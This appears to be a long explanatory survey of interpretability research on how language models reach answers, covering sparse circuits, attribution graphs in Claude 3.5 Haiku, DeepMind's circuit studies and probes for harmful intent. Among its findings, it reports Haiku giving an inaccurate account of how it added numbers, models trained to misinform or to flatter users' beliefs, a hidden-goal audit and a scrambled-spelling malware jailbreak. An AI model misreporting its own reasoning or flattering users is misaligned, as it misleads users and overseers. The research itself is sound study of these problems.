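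The circuit for closing a quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. For example, it would have to close the quotation in `print("hello world`, whose tokens are `print`, `("`, `hello` and `world`.

1. At `("`, one node signals a double quotation mark. A different node would signal a single one.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these signals. The first detects a quotation mark of either kind, and has an activation of 1 at `("` and 0 elsewhere. The second identifies the kind, and is 1 for double, −1 for single and 0 for other tokens.
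3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at `world` is always 5, whatever the text. The attention scores are therefore 5 for `("` and 0 for the other three tokens, which gives `("` a share of e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 3), or 98%.
4. The head passes on 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. A positive result raises the score of a closing double quotation mark. If the text had opened with a single one, the result would have been −0.98, and the model would have closed with a single one.

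This is much closer to an explanation of a computer program than the account of GPT-2's name task, where the smallest unit was an entire attention head. But the circuit's components have 41 connections in total, so they may have other functions that don't show up in this task.

The other circuits that the paper describes in detail are less tidy:

| Task | Main components | Their connections to the rest of the model |
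|---|---|---|
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 6 channels | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

For the bracket task, the researchers also left 59 further components and 1,217 connections out of their description. They still understood enough to predict an error. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

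### The price of readability

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for such blocks can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues expect better software to help, but argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

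Sparsity also makes models less capable. Of two models with the same total number of weights, the one with more zeros has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, but the team could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the smallest Gemma 3 model has. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both this limit and the amount of computing needed as unsolved problems.

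For these reasons, the paper rules out using the method to fully explain a leading model or to train one that is readable from the start. leogao (2025) announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how it would scale to larger circuits. He presumed that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper itself acknowledges a worse possibility, that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

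### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues took an existing four-layer ordinary model and trained a sparse model to go with it, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. The training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded a match with the ordinary model's usual next-token probabilities when either model was given translated activations partway through.

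The researchers then looked for a readable node in the sparse model, changed it, and translated the change into the ordinary model. In the quotation-mark task, they gave both models text with a double quotation mark and shifted the sparse model's quote-type node towards the value it takes for a single quotation mark. The translated change made the ordinary model much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. In a second task, the model had to put a colon after `while True` but start a new line after `return True`. Changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

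This shows that a readable node in one model can help locate a pattern that controls another model. The ordinary model may still calculate that pattern differently, since the bridges only had to match the activations between layers. Both models were also tiny. OpenAI suggests training bridged models on narrow subjects, such as deception or refusals, which would need less compute than explaining everything a large model does.

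### Can small circuits mislead?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated OpenAI's main experiment using short English sentences instead of code. Sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But he found that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the full model does not use.

In one test, he searched for a circuit that would do an absurd task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Nobody had trained the model to do the absurd task, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things. A commenter on the post suggests that, with many nodes to choose from, a search can remove a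 combination whose side effects add up to the desired answer.

Drori also compared what the same nodes did before and after the search. In the small circuit, one node signalled whether a sentence was a question, which it did not do in the full model. In another case, the full model used attention to find a name, while the circuit spread its attention evenly and relied on nodes that barely responded to anything except names.

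The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Every sentence Drori used for the search had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by checking the second name and choosing the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits he found were nearly always wrong and so would have been poor predictors of its answers.

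These results don't refute the quotation-mark circuit. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI replaced them with averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". OpenAI had checked that deleting its circuits ruined performance, and had acknowledged that they would fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts. Drori criticizes the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study what individual weights do across the full range of training text, rather than on a chosen task.

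### Follow-up work and deployed models

OpenAI has also kept using sparse autoencoders, now to look for the causes of bad behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied one model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they collected good and bad answers to the same prompts. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad answers, typically using a dictionary of 2 million features.

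In both cases, the feature that came first was one associated with outrage and extreme language, which the researchers called "provocative". Amplifying it in separate, well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. This is good evidence that the feature can cause such behaviour, but it does not show how the model comes to activate the feature or what happens between the feature and the answer. OpenAI does not name the models or say that it had released either of them.

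The weight-sparse research appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 with the same limit on model size. OpenAI built its GPT-4 dictionary when the model was deployed, but the dictionary does not trace how GPT-4 arrived at any answer. The quotation-mark circuit traces an answer from start to finish, but in a model that OpenAI built for research.

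## Two answers traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic published an attempt to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was selling to customers, arrived at its answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of Haiku's answers. Two of the simplest were the capital of the state containing Dallas and the sum of 36 and 59.

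### Replacing neurons with features

OpenAI's sparse autoencoder did not show how GPT-4 gets from one layer to the next. Anthropic therefore used a transcoder, which imitates a layer of neurons. It is trained to produce the same output as the neurons from the same input, with a penalty for having many features active at once.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The formulas for layer ℓ are:

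- Features: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
- Imitated output: ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the list of numbers that enters the layer, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the neurons' output. W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights. JumpReLU keeps a feature's score if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

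Letting features reach later layers makes the results easier to read, because models often strengthen the same signal over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But if the original model does go through those steps, the shorter account is less faithful.

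Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active for an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so by this measure it misses roughly a fifth of what the neurons do.

Anthropic replaces the neurons at every layer with features and calls the result a replacement model. On its own, it imitates the original poorly. The researchers tested one for a small 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

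To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make two repairs. They add back the difference between the neurons' real and imitated output at each layer and position, which they call an error node. They also copy the original model's attention shares for that prompt, along with the numbers it divides by to keep its activations at a steady scale, and hold these fixed. The repaired version gives exactly the same output as the original. Even a useless transcoder would match once everything it missed was added back, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

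### How the graph shows influence

The researchers then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The first term, a_s, is the source's activation. The second is the weight of the connection on this prompt. To calculate this weight, the researchers take the pattern that the source adds to the model's activations, follow it through the frozen attention, and measure how strongly the target responds to the result.

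Suppose a "Dallas" feature adds 1 and 0.5 to two entries in a list. Attention carries half of this to the final position and doesn't otherwise change it. A "Texas" feature there multiplies the two entries by 0.8 and 0.4. The weight is then 0.5 × (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.5. With made-up activations, the inputs to the "Texas" feature might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
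| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If 3.0 is above the threshold, it becomes the "Texas" feature's activation, two-thirds of which came from "Dallas". Nobody can trace the 0.4 from error nodes any further back, because those nodes have no inputs.

The contributions add up only because the researchers froze attention. In the real model, a stronger "Dallas" feature might also change which words the model attends to, so doubling its activation would not simply double its contribution.

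An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the features and error nodes to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert the inputs to each node into shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, then multiply the shares along each path and add the results. If A is the table of shares, the total influence is B = A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers two-step paths, A³ three-step paths, and so on.

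In the made-up example, "Dallas" supplies 67% of the input to "Texas". Suppose "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and this feature supplies 60% of the input to the final score. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer along this path is 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 20%. Pruning removes the nodes and connections with the least influence. It typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph still explains 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

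Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all the cases they wanted to describe.

The finished graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change groups of features in Haiku itself, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and measure the effects on other features and on the answer. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to fit their explanation to the results. However, some of the checks cannot fail, because the technique fixes what the neurons produce up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer always agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer.

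### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by recalling a similar sentence it memorised during training.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for both steps. The "Texas" group has features for several subjects related to the state, including one for its law and government. The "capital" group includes features that respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. A third group promotes the names of capitals in general, and a fourth promotes the word "Austin". One feature in the "Austin" group usually responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers grouped it with the others because of its effect on the output.

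The main route through the graph works as follows:

1. The "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state".
2. Meanwhile, the "capital" features activate those that promote the names of capitals.
3. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features.

The "Dallas" features also contribute directly to the "say Austin" features, without going through "Texas". Haiku therefore seems to do both of the things the researchers had considered here, reasoning to the answer and remembering it.

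When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. The "say a capital" features hardly changed. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but largely didn't affect the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

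The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and recorded the features for California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised answer to the Dallas sentence would not explain the switch to California's capital.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and a strong enough activation could override even a shortcut that normally matters a lot. They also tried places that are not US states, and some of these needed stronger activation to change the answer. The researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit.

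The graph shows that "Dallas" activates "Texas", but not how Haiku's weights came to store the fact that Dallas is in Texas during training, or which texts that fact came from.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic lets researchers check a feature's label much more thoroughly. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In a plot of these results, a feature that depends on the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that depends on last digits appears as a grid.

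Haiku uses several paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. A second path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The researchers also found a path of medium precision.

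The results combine because only one number near 92 ends in 5. To see how this could work, suppose the size path gives 5 points to 92 and half a point less for each unit of distance from it, down to zero, while the last-digit path gives 4 points to every number ending in 5.

| Possible answer | Size path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
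| 105 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Neither path alone would produce 95. The size estimate can be off by 3 and the answer will still be 95, but if it is off by more than 5, another number ending in 5 will be closer.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature's score is a sum of its inputs, so for numbers x and y we can write it as f(x) + g(y). Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its scores would have to satisfy:

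[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining those with the same total.

Interventions mostly supported the account. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the feature for the pair, Haiku's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if it still had an estimate of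 the size but had lost the last digit.

The same features are also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 active in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it unlikely that Haiku had memorised the answer to "36+59". The researchers did not explain how Haiku recognises that a list of references calls for addition, and they describe this as a challenge for future work.

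### What Claude says it did

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary conversation, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before.

Part of Claude's description is close to what happened, since one path does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But the part about carrying the 1 doesn't match. In the school method, the tens depend on the result of adding the ones. In Haiku, suppressing the last-digit path left the estimate of the sum's size mostly unchanged. The path that estimates the size doesn't need a carried 1, because it works with approximate values of the full numbers, such as "near 36" and "near 60", and never adds the tens separately.

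Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two abilities. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training data. It learned to add through adjustments to its weights, and nothing required the two to agree. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training. The graph also leaves out some of Haiku's calculation, so carrying could still happen in the missing part. Still, if someone had asked Claude how it added these numbers, it would have described a correct method for getting 95 that was not the one it used.

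### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Other researchers had already studied addition in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many rules of thumb that each narrow down the answer. One neuron they describe, in layer 30, promotes tokens including "5", "05" and "005". They class it under two heuristics, one for a pattern in the result's digits and one for the range the result falls in.

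This agrees well with Anthropic's account. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same heuristics in their features. They also identified the lookup step and the connections between features, and call the result a "graph of heuristics". One group broke its model into neurons and the other into transcoder features, so the agreement is unlikely to come from the transcoder alone.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), whose work Ameisen and colleagues summarise, started instead with how models represent numbers. They found a representation of size, as well as patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, models add numbers as if turning the hands of several clocks.

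On a clock with ten positions, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding the turns gives 1.5, which is the same position as 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On a clock with 100 positions, the turns are 0.36 and 0.59, and their sum, 0.95, is position 95. People describe this as addition by trigonometry because a model can store each position as a sine and a cosine and combine them with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

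The clock and heuristic procedures overlap. If each clock's reading is wrong by up to 0.03 of a turn, the clock with 100 positions could read anything from 92 to 98, which gives an estimate of size. The clock with ten positions would read between 4.7 and 5.3, which clearly gives a last digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues similarly describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method.

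They also found features that repeating patterns cannot describe, including some that respond to sums starting with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. But they concede that some of their less important features may be side effects of the repeating patterns found by Kantamneni and Tegmark. So the accounts, none of which involves carrying a 1, conflict only if someone claims that clocks or heuristics are the whole procedure. Otherwise they mostly describe the same calculation at different levels, which is a milder case of the problem that several circuits can fit one behaviour.

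### Why attention stays unexplained

A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word, because the researchers copied the attention shares from the original model without explaining them. They also held these shares fixed when they tested the method, so the tests also leave out any effect that depends on a change in attention.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this removes the whole explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that features for "Sally" raised the score of "Sally", but not how Haiku found the right word. Haiku probably used an induction head, which finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Wang and colleagues had included such heads in their account of GPT-2, so Ameisen and colleagues say that the new method could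 count as a step backwards in this case.

A multiple-choice answer was similarly hard to explain. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but that doesn't explain how it identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they had to guess at much of the rest.

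Attention is harder to trace than neurons because each attention score depends on a query and a key, usually from different positions in the text, and is most naturally explained by pairs of features. With 235 active features at each position, one attention head could involve about 55,000 feature pairs for just two positions. Several heads may also act together, in which case explaining each one separately could be misleading.

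Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that explains attention in terms of such interactions and adds the results to attribution graphs. Not all researchers have adopted it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoder features to study whether models plan ahead, still treats attention as fixed.

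### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they counted as satisfying. They also chose the prompts, so the rate for ordinary customers' questions could be quite different. The published examples are successes, and the researchers say that even for these, they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

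Sometimes the features are missing. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see the features connected with refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

Missing features also make negative results hard to interpret. In another study, the researchers found that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of poetry. They found features for the planned word in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature.

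Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active for all of them. A person has to notice that many narrow features do the same job, and can make mistakes even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for the pair 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5, because they had seen only the texts in which it was active. They discovered the mistake from the plot of 10,000 sums, but nobody can make such a plot for refusals or medical advice.

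The researchers also switched features off and compared the effects with what the graphs predicted. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse many layers later. A long chain of steps in a graph therefore deserves less confidence than a short one, unless someone has tested the steps.

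The work is slow too. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting tests. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains a single token. At one to two hours per graph, tracing all of a 200-word answer would take at least 200 to 400 hours, even if every graph were readable. Many of those tokens would be of no interest, but someone would first have to decide which ones mattered. The figures also leave out the resources needed to train the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues call significant.

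### Open models and newer versions of Claude

Outsiders don't have Haiku's weights, but they can use the method on other models. Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and had already used it to study multi-step reasoning in Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. Users can generate graphs on the website Neuronpedia and test them by changing features. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained new cross-layer transcoders for *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It largely followed Anthropic's procedure but replaced JumpReLU with a simpler function.

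Such work shows that other people can use the method, but it does not confirm the routes Anthropic found in Haiku, since another model might have learned to add or recall capitals differently.

Some researchers have since tried to reduce the labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automatically groups related features, a step Anthropic's researchers did by hand. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

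An ordinary attribution graph works backwards from a token in the answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead works backwards from a concept detected by a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. This could help explain why a model represents a concept, whether or not that concept appears in the next word.

Anthropic has also tried attribution graphs on a later production model, Claude Opus 4.6. That model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, lists the graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic experimented with when assessing the model's alignment. This doesn't mean Anthropic traced Opus 4.6 as fully as Haiku. It does not appear to have published a comparable set of traced answers for any production model newer than Haiku, so the most detailed public accounts of how Claude reaches an answer still concern a small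 model from October 2024.

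## What Google DeepMind found when it tried to reverse-engineer answers

Google DeepMind's researchers were trying to reverse-engineer language models well before Anthropic traced answers in Haiku. In 2023 they asked whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would also work on a model with about 600 times as many parameters. Later that year they tried to explain how neurons look up a fact, which the circuit for GPT-2's name task doesn't do. In both projects, they found the right parts of the model but could not fully explain what those parts do.

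### Picking a letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a research model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, on six subjects in which it does well. Each question has four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to reply with a letter.

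To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must decide which answer is right and then find its letter. Smaller models can't do the second step. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26% on the exam when it had to give the letter, about what guessing would achieve, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead. Chinchilla itself scored 68% with letters. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter.

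A model's final scores are, apart from a scaling factor, the sum of what each head and each layer of neurons adds, so the researchers could calculate how much each part directly contributed to the right letter's score. Just 32 heads and 13 layers of neurons supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

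The most interesting of these parts are the "correct letter" heads, which work roughly as follows:

1. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt.
2. The correct letter heads turn this information into a query. The key at each label encodes something like its place in the list, so a query for the third item matches the key at C.
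3. The heads copy the value at C, which raises the score of "C".

Lieberum and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for the content gatherers. Some of the other heads attend to the same letter whichever answer is right, and most of the 13 layers of neurons favour one or two letters. The two parts with the largest direct contributions also had much less effect when the researchers swapped their activations one at a time, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

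The researchers compressed each correct letter head's queries and keys to three numbers without harming its performance. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form a tetrahedron, with one letter at each corner.

The correct letter heads seem to depend partly on an answer's place in the list and partly on the particular letters A to D. Changing the punctuation between answers had little effect, but when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads did not seem to help. The researchers wrote a short program to describe a head, but warned that its names for the keys and queries were correct only "to a first approximation".

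The study does not explain how Chinchilla knows which answer is right. The content gatherers attend to the right answer, so earlier parts of the model must already have picked it out, and the researchers left those parts to future work. For an example question about when Marx thought religion would disappear, they could largely explain why Chinchilla writes "C" once it has picked the third answer, but not why it picks that answer.

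### Looking up an athlete's sport

A model often needs a stored fact to choose the right answer. To find out how a model retrieves one, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can find the sport.

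They located the main stages of the lookup. (Layers again count from zero.)

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".
2. The neurons in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined names into a representation of the person, which includes the sport.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" attend to "Jordan" and pass the sport on to the output.

The researchers reduced the lookup to five layers of neurons, which still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. But those layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the researchers could not work out how the neurons turn a name into a sport.

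The researchers tested two ideas. The simpler was that individual neurons detect a full name in a single step, becoming active for "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not for either name alone. But the neurons that pass on the sport were already receiving signals that depended on the combination of names, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining. The other idea was that the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code, which later layers look up in a table. An arbitrary code would contain no information about the sport, but the researchers could read the sport more and more accurately through those first layers. That rules out the pure version of the idea. A looser version may be partly true, but they found it very hard to prove or disprove.

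Nanda and colleagues think the task itself is the difficulty. GPT-2's name task follows a rule with an intermediate step, detecting that "John" occurs twice, which researchers can look for inside the model. But knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. The model has to memorise each fact, and training does not favour storing them in a way that people can read. The researchers had no more success with tiny networks that memorised random labels for pairs of numbers, even though they knew all the training data.

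The DeepMind researchers essentially gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person. They suspect that the lookup may be impossible to interpret but say they are far from ruling out other approaches. They had only 1,500 facts with which to study 50,000 neurons, so several explanations could have fitted the data.

The DeepMind researchers recommended treating the lookup of facts as a table whose workings nobody needs to understand, and studying what later layers do with the results. This may be enough to explain many answers. If we know that a model has retrieved "Texas" for "Dallas", we can follow how it gets to "Austin". But without understanding the lookup, it is hard to check that we have found all the facts the neurons supply, which probably include the capital of Peru.

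### What a probe can detect

The researchers measured how readable the sport was with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To make one for basketball, they could collect names of athletes with the right labels, run the model on each name, and record the activations at one layer. Training then finds weights that separate the basketball players from the rest. A linear probe calculates:

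- Score = w · x + b
- Probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned number. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −2, and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 82%.

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the property it detects. The toy network from the first section, which detects whether two inputs differ, is an example. Its two neurons have activations of (0, 0) when neither input is 1, (1, 0) when one input is, and (2, 1) when both are. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 therefore gives 0, 1 and 1 in these three cases, which perfectly detects whether at least one input is 1, even though no part of the network calculates this.

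A successful probe shows that information is present at a certain point in the model in an easily readable form. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information, and even an intervention would not reveal how the model produced it. In the athlete study, probes showed where the athlete's sport became readable, but not how the model looked it up.

### Sparse autoencoders lose to a simpler method

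Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a dictionary of features. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so the team tested whether the dictionaries were useful for a practical job. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to do something it should refuse. Others contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as repeat it in capital letters. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The researchers expected a classifier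 based on a few readable features to handle the new prompts better, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations identified harmful prompts almost perfectly. The researchers measured the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. For the linear probe, this was 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between them and the linear probe.

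The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On new prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training, so the autoencoders had lost some information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues don't know why the features did badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right concepts. The features did reveal a flaw in the data. One feature that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the flaw, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

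The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It said that this test alone would not have been enough to justify the change, but other groups had published similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flawed data, though they did not rule out that the autoencoders help with other tasks.

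### The case for keeping sparse autoencoders

The main defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are most useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, whereas the test was for a property chosen in advance. Google's team largely agrees. It credits them with revealing that models represent whether they recognise a person or thing, and with helping researchers find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. OpenAI's discovery of the "provocative" feature behind some bad answers is another example. But such a discovery is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, and simpler methods may find the same thing. In the hidden-goal exercise, the researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search.

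Smith and colleagues also cite work by Bricken and others in which sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. But they point out that in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, using the highest activations did not consistently beat probes with their own attention step.

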